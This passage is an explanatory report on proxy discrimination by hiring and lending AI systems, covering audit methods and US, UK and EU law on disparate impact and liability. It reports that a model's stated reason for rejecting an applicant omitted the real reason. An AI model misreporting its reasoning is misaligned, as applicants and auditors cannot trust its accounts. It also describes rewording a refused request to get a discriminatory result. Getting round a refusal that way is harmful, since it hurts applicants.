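Researchers have also tried to define proxies precisely enough for a program to find them. In 2017, Anupam Datta and colleagues proposed a test in which a component of a system counts as a proxy if it is associated with the protected characteristic and influences the decision. The component can be a single input, such as a postcode, or a value the system calculates from several inputs. The auditor sets the minimum strength for both the association and the influence.

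The auditor measures influence by replacing the component's value with one drawn at random from the population and counting how often the decision changes. Half of the divided city's applicants live in the north, so for a system that selects northerners, a random location changes the decision half the time. Location is also strongly associated with the group, so it meets both conditions. It would have no influence if the system had the postcode on file but did not use it. A driving licence that affected the decision would not meet the association condition if equal shares of both groups had one.

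This test can find proxies that a comparison of outcomes misses. Suppose a system hires northerners for day shifts and southerners for night shifts, and half of each group applies for each shift. The system selects 80% of group A's day applicants and 20% of its night applicants, and the reverse for group B, so the overall selection rate is 50% for both groups. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would find them equal, but location would still meet both of Datta's conditions.

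The auditor needs the program itself and data on people whose group is known. This is feasible for a scoring formula whose steps someone can list, but a language model's answer depends on billions of numbers and has no such list. The closest equivalent to such a step is the direction for race that Karvonen and Marks found in a model's activations. It met both conditions, because it was associated with race and neutralising it changed the model's decisions, but finding it required access to the model's internal state.

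*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses logic instead of statistics. Its program looks for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever else is true of that person. It starts with all the facts and removes them one at a time. If the decision could then differ for a possible applicant who shares the remaining facts, the program puts the fact back.

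They demonstrate this with a small model, trained on German credit data, that rates an applicant called Yahya a good risk. The facts that guarantee this rating are his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, that he is single and that he wants to buy a car. His sex is not among them, but the dataset contains no single women who wanted a car loan, so the explanation applies only to men. Sonna and Grastien count this as proxy discrimination in Yahya's favour.

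They then check whether women have an equivalent route to the same result. The model also approves a woman who is not single but has the same age, savings and loan length, so they judge the decision fair after all. That verdict depends on their assumption about which women are equivalent to Yahya.

Unlike a selection rate, the method can explain an individual decision. It also reveals a problem with paired tests, because an auditor who changed only Yahya's sex would create an applicant unlike anyone in the data. But the definition of a proxy is very strict, since the facts must reveal the characteristic with certainty. One single woman who wanted a car loan would break the link in the example. In the divided city, a northern address would not count as a proxy for group A, because a fifth of northerners belong to group B.

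The auditor also needs reliable facts about the population and a model that a logic program can search completely. Yahya's application has ten yes-or-no entries, so there are only 1,024 possible applicants to search. A logic program could not search all possible covering letters this way.

### Testing how much a feature reveals

The test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, from November 2026, does not require access to the model at all. The auditor examines a dataset and checks whether any value of a feature, or any range of values, is too strongly linked to a group. If the group makes up a share π of the population, the limit is

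*T* = *B*π ÷ (1 − π + *B*π).

Here *B* is how many times more common a value must be inside the group than outside it for the auditor to consider it too revealing. If *B* is 19 and the group is half the population, a value counts as a proxy when at least 95% of the people who have it belong to the group. With the same *B*, the threshold is 37% for a group that makes up 3% of the population. If the auditor used 95% for the small group as well, the test would flag a value only if it were at least about 614 times more common inside the group than outside.

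Because the test uses the most revealing value, it can find proxies that an average would hide. In one simulation, only 1% of people had a trait, but 92% of those who had it belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. The correlation between trait and group was just 0.19, which an auditor might well have ignored. But a value shared by very few people can look revealing by chance, so the paper recommends allowing for that uncertainty.

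The result depends heavily on *B*. In the divided city, a northern address is four times as common in group A as in group B. The paper's simulations use a *B* of 19, and at that level the postcode would pass, although selecting by it gives group B only a quarter of group A's chances. Its example with real census data uses a *B* of 3, which lowers the limit for equal groups to 75%, so the postcode would fail. The paper leaves the choice of *B* to each organisation, and a lender that wants to keep a profitable feature has a reason to choose a high one. Upstart, which funded the research, has patents pending on the method.

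The auditor needs to know people's groups, and guessing them makes proxies look weaker than they are. In the paper's example, the estimated probability of belonging to the group is 90% for real members and 10% for everyone else. A value that indicates the group 95% of the time then appears to do so only 86% of the time, so the auditor has to lower the limit.

The test shows what a feature could reveal, but not whether a system uses it. It also checks features one at a time, so the three weak signals in the earlier example would each pass, even with *B* set at 3, although together they can reveal the group. The paper suggests adapting the idea to language models by training a classifier to estimate a person's group from their text, but does not test this.

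### When each user writes the criteria

All these methods work best on a system that applies the same criteria to everyone. With a chatbot, each recruiter writes her own criteria and can change them between sessions, so a company's overall figures combine results from many different sets of criteria.

Suppose ten recruiters each handle 400 applicants, half of them over 50. Nine recruiters select 20% of both age groups. The tenth asks for recent graduates, and selects 20% of the younger applicants but only 4% of the older ones. Across the company, the selection rates are 20% for younger applicants and 18.4% for older ones, a ratio of 0.92, and the gap is not statistically significant even with 4,000 applicants. But the tenth recruiter selected 40 younger people and eight older ones, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

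The company should therefore check each recruiter separately, but doing so creates false alarms. If ten recruiters all select fairly and the company tests each at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look biased. A stricter standard for each test reduces that risk but makes smaller gaps easier to miss.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same request. An assistant might, for example, ignore age entirely but shortlist a borderline applicant in half of its runs. If she applied twice, as the woman did at iTutorGroup, there would be a 25% chance that the assistant rejected her under her real date of birth and accepted her under a later one. She would reasonably suspect age discrimination, even though the difference was due to chance.

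The remedy is to run both versions many times. Distinguishing a 50% chance of selection from a 30% chance takes about 90 runs of each version, which an employer can easily arrange but an applicant cannot. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the model's *temperature* (how randomly it chooses words) to zero. This reduces noise in an audit, but an employer's chatbot may run at a higher temperature, so the auditor should also test the system as people use it.

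An assistant's explanation for rejecting someone may leave out the real reason, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks, so auditors cannot rely on it. But it can still suggest what to test. If the stated reason is a lack of recent experience, the auditor can add some to the CV and see whether the decision changes.

Most of these checks depend on a record of the prompt. In the iTutorGroup case, the alleged rule was part of the software, so it was still there when the woman reapplied a day later. A criterion that a recruiter types into a prompt may apply for only one session. By the time a rejected applicant reapplies, the recruiter may have deleted the conversation, and the assistant may be working from a different request.

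Without the log, an investigator might find that a shortlist contained too few older people, but could not tell whether the recruiter asked for that, the employer's system prompt caused it, or the model introduced the bias itself. Even a complete log may not be enough to identify the cause if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model, because repeating the search on a newer version would test a different system.

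## Why is proxy discrimination harder to prove in law than explicit exclusion?

Suppose a 56-year-old woman is left off the recruiter's shortlist and sues the employer. What she has to prove depends on what the recruiter typed, which she has never seen. The table shows three possibilities under US law.

| What the recruiter did | What the applicant must prove | How the employer can reply |
|---|---|---|
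| Told the assistant to leave out everyone over 50 | The instruction led to her rejection | She would have missed the shortlist anyway, or a narrow exception applies |
| Asked for recent graduates in order to avoid older people | The recruiter chose the criterion because of age | The recruiter had another reason |
| Asked for recent graduates without thinking about age | A particular practice harmed older applicants as a group | The practice has a sufficient justification |

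### An explicit instruction

A written instruction to exclude people over 50 is *direct evidence*, meaning that a court doesn't have to infer the recruiter's intent. The applicant still has to connect the instruction to her own rejection. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a worker who sues under the federal age discrimination law must prove that the employer would have decided differently but for her age. Under Title VII, a worker who alleges race or sex discrimination need only prove that the characteristic was a motivating factor, although she recovers less if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway.

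The employer might argue that the assistant ignored the instruction, or that the applicant lacked a licence the job required. If the employer kept the prompts and applications, an expert could rerun the search without the instruction and see whether the applicant makes the shortlist.

### Proving why someone chose a proxy

If the log contains only "recent graduates", the applicant has to prove that the recruiter chose that criterion in order to exclude older people, not just that the recruiter knew it would exclude most of them. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans preference for state jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. The legislators knew this, but they hadn't passed the law to keep women out. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts draw a similar line in employment law. A recruiter who wanted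 trainees, and accepted that few would be over 50, has much the same defense.

Defendants rarely admit that they meant to discriminate, so courts allow people to prove intent indirectly. A job applicant, for example, can first show that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her in suspicious circumstances. The employer then gives a reason, and she tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. The burden of proving discrimination stays with her throughout, even though the employer knows far more about what happened.

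In *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court listed some of the evidence that can reveal a hidden purpose, including the sequence of events before a decision, departures from normal procedure, what the decision-makers said at the time, and how much more the decision affected one group than others. A complete chat log could supply the first three. If the recruiter first asked the assistant to exclude older people, was refused, and then asked for recent graduates, the order of the messages would be strong evidence, much stronger than the second message alone.

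Suspicious timing does not always convince a judge that an employer meant to discriminate. The US power company Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it imposed a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The trial court still found no discriminatory intent. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts this history in a footnote.

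In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the workers who sued. It held that an employer could violate Title VII without intending to discriminate, if its requirements excluded black workers and had no significant relation to doing the job well. This ruling began disparate-impact liability.

### Proving a disparate impact

Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

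1. The applicant proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer proves that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less effect on the group.

Chatbots complicate the first step because it can be unclear what the practice is. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better ones. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, and that the workers had to identify which of the company's hiring practices produced the imbalance.

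In the last section's example, only one of the ten recruiters asked for recent graduates. The disparity is obvious if the challenged practice is her criterion, but too small to be statistically significant if it is the company's use of the assistant. An applicant who hasn't seen the prompts can only challenge the company's use of the assistant, and would probably lose.

Title VII partly remedies this by allowing a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if a claimant can show that its elements can't be separated for analysis. This rule fits a model that ranks people on hundreds of details at once, but not the ten recruiters, because anyone with the logs could separate their requests.

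Older cases about managers' discretion raise the same difficulty. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a disparate-impact claim against a bank that left promotions to its supervisors' judgement. But in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it rejected a class action for about 1.5 million women, partly because they had not shown that the local managers who decided pay and promotion used their discretion in a common way. Letting recruiters write their own prompts gives them similar discretion. A company would be easier to sue if its shared system prompt told the AI to prefer recent graduates than if each recruiter typed that instruction separately.

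The third step is partly easier with an AI system than with human managers. An expert with the 400 files could ask the assistant for people with recent training instead of recent degrees, and count the older applicants on the new shortlist. Proving that the alternative is equally effective is much harder, because the employer never hired the people on the new shortlist, so nobody knows how they would have performed.

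Disparate-impact claims are harder to win when they concern age. The Supreme Court allowed them under the federal age law in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer can defeat one by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that outside applicants can't bring these claims. In the second case, *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job advertised for people with no more than seven years' experience. The court decided that the relevant provision protects only existing employees. In the six states those two courts cover, our applicant has no federal claim unless she can prove intent.

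### Getting hold of the prompt

An American claimant can normally demand an employer's internal documents once her lawsuit is under way. But the employer can first ask the court to dismiss the case, which will survive only if her complaint contains enough facts to make the claim plausible. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to enforce this requirement firmly in disparate-impact cases. In its view, the complaint must name the specific practice and include facts that plausibly show it caused the disparity. An applicant who knows only that she applied and heard nothing may be unable to do either.

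Borrowers are better placed than job applicants to prove proxy discrimination, because US lenders must tell applicants the specific reasons for refusing a loan, while private employers have no general duty to explain a rejection. If the lender's reasons are accurate, a borrower may learn which criterion to challenge.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the American student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, that its lending had broken consumer protection and fair lending laws. The allegations included both kinds of claim. There was no trial, so no court decided whether they were true.

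Campbell alleged that Earnest had a "knockout" rule that automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, the US document for permanent residents. She also objected to the use of the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college in Earnest's model for refinancing student loans. She alleged that this factor made black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or to get worse terms.

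The knockout rule was the simpler allegation to prove, because an investigator who found it in the company's instructions would know whom it excluded and why. But it was not a pure case of explicit exclusion. Federal credit law does not list immigration status as a protected characteristic, though it does list national origin, which is closely linked. A lender may also consider immigration status for some purposes, such as working out whether it could recover the debt.

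Challenging the use of the college default rate required much more evidence. An investigator would need the model, the results for a large number of applicants, and their race. Lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications, so the investigator would have to estimate it, with the errors described in the last section. Earnest could then have argued that the default rate helped to predict who would repay. The state's best reply might have been that an applicant's own income and payment history would predict repayment as well, without penalising her for the debts of others who attended the same college, but only the lender's data could show whether that was true.

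Campbell could investigate the company before going to court, which a rejected borrower could not. Her office also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. An inaccurate reason is more harmful in a proxy case because the borrower may overlook the criterion that led to the refusal. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to set up a system to oversee its models and test them for fair lending.

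### Federal employment law in 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC. It concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional, but only as a way of finding practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It also concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they went further.

The Office proposed three limits. First, the employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Second, the claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not some other practice or outside factor. Third, the claimant would have to identify an alternative that works just as well, and would lose if its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

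The first limit would make a large difference. Under the old guidelines, an employer whose selection method had an adverse impact was expected to carry out a *validation study*, research showing that the method identifies good workers. The Office counted between 19 and 34 items of essential documentation, depending on the type of study, and considered this far too burdensome. It would instead presume that common requirements are related to the job, including high-school graduation, one of the two requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*.

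A proxy that a system learned by itself would be especially easy to defend under this standard. In the divided city, the system favours northerners because this helps predict who will stay, so the employer can truthfully call the preference helpful. The same is true of almost any feature a model learns from real outcomes. The claimant would have to win on the third step by finding an equally accurate system that relies less on postcodes.

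The Office based much of its argument on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act. The court held that a discriminatory result violates the relevant section of the Act only if the circumstances strongly suggest intent. The Office thinks Title VII must be read the same way. Since *Callais* concerned voting districts, that is a prediction about how the court would rule on Title VII.

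The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Judges don't have to follow it, and private claims under Title VII continue. The Office said that age raises different constitutional questions and left the age discrimination law out of the opinion, so the three limits would not directly affect our 56-year-old.

The effect on the EEOC has been considerable. On 30 June it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), and in December it voted to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department's opinion is a risk to employers, as former leaders of the agency have said, because an employer that stops checking its selection rates can still lose a lawsuit brought by a private claimant.

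Statistics are also still useful in cases about intent. The Office accepts that they can support a claim that an employer intentionally discriminates as a regular practice, particularly when combined with workers' own accounts. A recruiter who asks for recent graduates in every search, including searches for senior managers, could still face such a claim.

### Credit and housing

The change to credit law is more direct because it altered a regulation. For almost 50 years, Regulation B included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, replaced this with a statement that the test does not apply.

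Under the Bureau's reading, neutral criteria are still unlawful if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. A loan officer who asks an AI system to favour certain postcodes in order to avoid black borrowers is still breaking the law. If the system selects the same postcodes while predicting defaults, and nobody intended to disadvantage black borrowers, the lender is not liable under that reading.

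A lender that learns what its model is doing and keeps using it falls between these two cases. The word "applied" might cover this lender, since intention can arise after the model is designed. But *Feeney* suggests that knowing about an effect is not the same as wanting it. The Bureau did not resolve this question, and when lenders asked it to confirm that statistical imbalances alone can't prove intentional discrimination, it left that to the courts.

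It also declined to confirm in the regulation that lenders may keep estimating borrowers' race to check their own decisions. Some lenders wanted that assurance because other federal and state laws still hold them liable for discriminatory effects. Without it, a cautious lender may test less, and if nobody looks for a proxy, it is unlikely that anyone can prove the lender intended to use it.

Under the new reading of the federal credit law, a claim like the one about Earnest's use of college default rates would fail unless the claimant could prove that the lender used those rates to disadvantage black or Hispanic borrowers. Massachusetts could still bring such a claim under its own law.

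The dispute over whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers unintentional discrimination is mostly about its wording. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court treated both phrases as referring to effects. The credit law only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a characteristic, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argues that it covers only intentional discrimination because it doesn't mention effects.

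Opponents reply that Congress passed the current version in 1976, five years after *Griggs*, and that a Senate report from that year cites *Griggs* as a guide to applying it. They add that one factor the law lists for setting punitive damages is the extent to which a violation was "intentional", which seems odd if every violation is intentional. The Bureau answers that intent has degrees. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Two appeals courts assumed that the law covers disparate impact and two others found that it does, but the Bureau says none of them analysed the text closely. The Bureau's textual argument is respectable, but the Bureau has to explain away a section of the Fair Housing Act that the Supreme Court read as covering effects even though it also lacks language about them.

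Courts can reject the Bureau's interpretation. Casey (2026) reported in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* that fair housing groups sued over the rule on 27 May. Two organisations brought another suit in October. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the May suit did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending.

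The Bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. A sign offering credit only to people under 65 would still be unlawful, but a lender may now direct encouraging adverts at one group without being treated as discouraging everyone else. NCLC fears that lenders will use online targeting to show their best products to selected groups. An explicit exclusion in an advert's audience settings could then be harder to challenge under Regulation B than one in its text.

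The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), and an agency can't overrule it. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its own 2013 regulation on these claims. That proposal was still pending after the department issued another one in August, on discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*. Meanwhile, tenants, buyers and people refused a mortgage can keep suing under the Act itself.

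| Field | Can people sue over effects alone? | Position of the federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs: race and sex | Yes, under Title VII | Only effects that suggest intent should count |
| Jobs: age | Yes, but two appeals courts exclude outside applicants | The 2026 opinion leaves age aside |
| Housing and home loans | Yes, since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling | HUD has proposed removing its regulation |
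| Other credit | Disputed | Not under the federal credit law |

### Should effects alone be enough?

The best argument against liability for effects alone is that it pushes employers to make decisions by race. In the standard example, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results, so those who had passed lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was itself intentional discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact.

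The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers constantly face this pressure, since nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. Chatbots arguably make the problem worse, because a recruiter can reword her request until the shortlist has the racial mix she wants, and nobody outside the company will know, whereas New Haven had to cancel an exam in public. The CFPB adds that lenders may abandon a new policy that would give more people credit, because they can't predict its effect on each group.

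The best argument for disparate-impact liability is that a test of intent cannot catch a proxy that nobody intended. If a system learns to prefer northerners, there may be no person whose motives a court could examine, but group B's applicants still lose the jobs. The test also misses some deliberate discrimination. The California Civil Rights Department (2026), opposing HUD's proposal, quoted the Supreme Court's statement that disparate-impact liability helps to counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". A recruiter who types "recent graduates" to avoid older people, but never says so, is an example of disguised animus.

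Supporters can also reply that the law does not require equal results, since an employer may keep a criterion it can justify. This is a good answer when the employer can prove the justification cheaply, but less so when proof requires an expensive study, so the Office has a point about the burden of the old guidelines. But the Office's own standard is much looser, because an employer has little reason to look for a fairer criterion if the current one only has to be helpful.

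On AI, the Bureau replied that any gap in the credit law is Congress's choice, and that liability for discriminatory effects could discourage AI models that would extend credit to more people. Opposing commenters argued that intent is hardest to prove when credit models are automated, and both sides may be right.

A sensible compromise would be to compare several criteria before using any and, among those that work equally well, choose the one that excludes the fewest people. *Ricci* seems to leave room for this, because the court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. The Office's opinion makes this riskier, because it describes even neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Evolv, the software company that dropped commuting distance because it could correlate with race, might have to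 defend that decision.

### States that name proxies

State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. This definition does not mention intent and matches what Tschantz calls capacity, so a criterion can be a proxy without being unlawful. The applicant still has to show that using the criterion discriminated, and the employer keeps its usual defences. The regulations give no figure for "closely", so the threshold is open to dispute, as it is for the statistical tests in the last section.

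Two other parts of the California rules may help someone who has never seen the prompt. Employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years, so an employer that deleted its recruiters' chats after a week could have trouble justifying the deletion. A court can also consider whether the employer tested for bias.

Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment and other employment decisions. It separately forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Because the law names the proxy, a claimant doesn't have to persuade a court that a zip code can stand for race. But she may still have to prove that the employer used it *as a proxy*. The manager who needs gas engineers near the depot would say that he used zip codes to estimate travel time, and the court would again have to examine his reasons.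 The ban on discriminatory effects may therefore be more useful to her than the ban on using zip codes as a proxy.

New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025, covering employment, housing, lending and other fields. Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* describes them as codifying the state's existing case law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade association of lenders. New York reminded lenders that its own fair lending law still applies.

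NFHA (2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections. An applicant's chances therefore depend increasingly on where she lives. But a company that uses one AI system across the country may have to meet the strictest state's standard, which would extend some of this protection to people in other states.

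### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

Under Britain's Equality Act, a claimant must identify a "provision, criterion or practice" that the employer applies to everyone, and show that it puts her group, and her, at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then justify it under the proportionate-means test. She does not have to prove that an equally effective alternative exists, although a tribunal will consider whether the employer could have achieved its aim with less harm. Our 56-year-old would have a better case in Leeds than in Chicago, because "recent graduates" fits the word "criterion" well and outside applicants can bring the claim.

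A British claimant also doesn't have to explain why a practice disadvantages her group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to be promoted. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and the rate for those aged 35 or over was about 37% of the rate for younger ones. Nobody knew why, and the UK Supreme Court held that the candidates didn't need to find out. This helps in a case about a language model, since even its developer may be unable to explain why it ranks one group lower. The claimant still needs the pass rates, which she can't get from an AI shortlist.

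The largest difference from the United States concerns the burden of proof. If a British claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination occurred, the employer loses unless it proves otherwise. EU law has a similar rule. The burden shifts in this way even when the claim is that the employer used a proxy intentionally, whereas an American claimant would bear the burden of persuading the court of the employer's motive throughout the case.

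A claimant must first prove enough facts to shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs in the company. Royal Mail did not call the managers who had rejected him to testify. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to count this against the company, and Efobi lost because he had not proved enough to shift the burden. A rejected applicant who suspects that an employer gave an AI system a discriminatory prompt, but can't produce the prompt, might fail in the same way.

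The EU's Court of Justice has been more willing to hold secrecy against an employer. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), workers could not tell which criteria determined their pay, and women earned less than men on average. The court held that if a pay system is this opaque and the comparison covers enough people, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a woman of Russian origin twice applied for a software job in Germany and received no interview and no explanation. The court decided that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's refusal to provide any information can be one of the facts that shift the burden of proof to the employer.

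The court also considered a location proxy in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at about head height elsewhere. It said people in that district tampered with them. The company's rule did not mention ethnicity, and the woman who complained was not Roma. The court held that this could still be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents. If it had not, the rule could be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that no less harmful measure would have protected its meters. The company had called the tampering common knowledge but produced no evidence of it for that district, and the court said the Bulgarian judges could consider this when deciding whether the burden of proof had shifted.

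## Who is responsible when a user prompts a system into discriminating?

The 56-year-old who missed the shortlist might blame the recruiter, the recruiter's employer, the firm that sold the hiring software or the company that built the model, and each of them controlled something different.

The recruiter, as the user, chose the criterion. Only she knows why she typed "recent graduates", and she could have asked for particular skills instead. Her employer, as the deployer, chose to use an AI system for shortlisting and decided which staff could use it and how long to keep the prompts and applications. The developer set the model's defaults, such as whether it refuses requests to exclude everyone over 50. If the employer bought its assistant from a hiring-software vendor, the vendor probably wrote the system prompt, and the employer may never have read it.

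Each party has limited knowledge or control. The developer doesn't know whether the job is a traineeship, the employer can't change how the model interprets "recent", and the recruiter can't see what other factors affected the model's output.

### Why the employer or landlord usually stays liable

An employer is normally responsible for a recruiter's discriminatory request, whatever tool the recruiter used. The federal employment laws cover employers and their agents, and in *Manhart* (1978) the Supreme Court remarked that an employer can't avoid its duties by handing a discriminatory programme to another company. Housing law is similar. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a property company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act for discrimination by its employees and agents.

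The recruiter may not be personally liable to the applicant under federal law. In *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that people can't sue individual supervisors under Title VII or the age discrimination law. One of its reasons was that an employer that has paid for a violation will quickly correct the employee responsible. This reasoning is less convincing when the employer never sees what its recruiters type. A landlord who types the request himself is both user and deployer, so the responsibility is his alone.

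Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Some providers in the UK audit tried to use contracts to pass all responsibility to recruiters, but a contract between two companies can't take away an applicant's claim and can only settle which of them eventually pays.

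The law is much less settled on whether the company behind the tool is also liable. Two long American lawsuits have dealt with parts of that question.

### Roommates.com

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. Before anyone could search or post, the site made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. They also had to say what kinds of people they would live with, mostly by choosing from drop-down menus.

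The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to filter searches and email alerts. A gay man, for example, would not hear about a room whose owner accepted only straight men. Registration ended with an empty box for "Additional Comments", where some people wrote that they wanted a white roommate or did not want a black Muslim.

Two fair housing groups sued under federal and California law. The trial court dismissed the federal claims because of section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provides. A site loses this immunity for content it helped create or develop.

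In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit decided by eight votes to three that Roommates.com had helped to develop all the content that depended on its menus. Chief Judge Kozinski (2008) reasoned that the company had written the questions, limited the possible answers and turned away anyone who didn't reply. An estate agent may not ask whether a client is Jewish, and he saw no reason to allow the equivalent online. His test was whether a site contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. He found that Roommates.com also did this through its search filter and email alerts, because it had designed them to use the answers.

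The site kept its immunity for the comment box because it published what users typed, unchanged, and never suggested that they mention race or religion. Kozinski added that the company couldn't have separated unlawful preferences from lawful ones without reviewing every comment. The Digital Media Law Project's *Roommates.com* compares this decision with one from a few weeks earlier, in which another appeals court gave craigslist immunity for housing notices that its users had written.

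Judge McKeown, writing for the three dissenters, objected that sorting and searching other people's information is the core of what interactive websites do. She thought distaste for housing discrimination had driven the majority's decision, and that the menus only organised what users chose to say about themselves.

A company that loses immunity may still not have broken the law. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that the company had violated both housing statutes, ordered it to stop, and awarded the groups almost $495,000 in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit threw out that judgment in 2012. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com*, Kozinski (2012) wrote that the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to roommates, though the site would clearly be violating the Act if it did.

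The Act covers the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which could mean only an independent home or also part of a shared one. Kozinski questioned whether the broader reading could sensibly apply to something as small as "a bottom bunk and half an armoire". More seriously, that reading would have stopped women from insisting on female roommates, and might have infringed the constitutional right to choose one's close companions. Courts prefer a plausible reading of a statute that avoids constitutional doubts, so the court limited "dwelling" to independent homes. It read California's statute the same way, with one judge dissenting.

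The company won because its users were free to discriminate. That defence would not help an employer or a landlord letting a whole flat.

### When the open box is a prompt

A chatbot's text box resembles the comment box because the user can type anything and the developer doesn't ask for a protected characteristic. Kozinski's example of an ordinary search engine also seems to favour developers. In his view, a search engine doesn't contribute to any illegality when someone searches for a "white roommate", because it is a neutral tool. He wanted courts to resolve close cases in favour of immunity so that websites wouldn't have to keep fighting lawsuits over what their users do. By this reasoning, if a recruiter tells an AI assistant to leave out everyone over 50, the illegality comes from the recruiter and not the developer.

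The argument against immunity is that section 230 protects a company only for information that someone else provides, and a chatbot writes the answer. Roommates.com displayed other people's comments, but when ChatGPT suggested that Blackham hire people aged 21 to 30, she had not typed those ages. This is closer to another of Kozinski's examples, in which an editor makes a user's message libellous by deleting "not" from a statement that someone did not steal an artwork.

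The test of material contribution would probably protect the developer if the recruiter asks for recent graduates and the model keeps everyone who graduated since 2024, because the model has added only the cut-off. It probably wouldn't protect the developer if she asks who will fit in and the model marks people down for signs of age, because the model's contribution then makes the result discriminatory. But to apply the test, a court would have to know what the model relied on.

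Section 230 may not cover a shortlist anyway, because an applicant who sues over one is complaining that a company rejected her, not that it published something.

Kozinski's point about reviewing every essay is weaker now, since a guardrail classifier can check each request automatically. But Congress passed section 230 partly to encourage such checks. A New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's libel because Prodigy removed some offensive messages, so companies were safer removing nothing. If courts treated a developer's filters as proof that it controls what users do, developers would have the same reason to filter less.

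The distinction also gives companies a legal reason to replace menus with text boxes, which outsiders can't inspect.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

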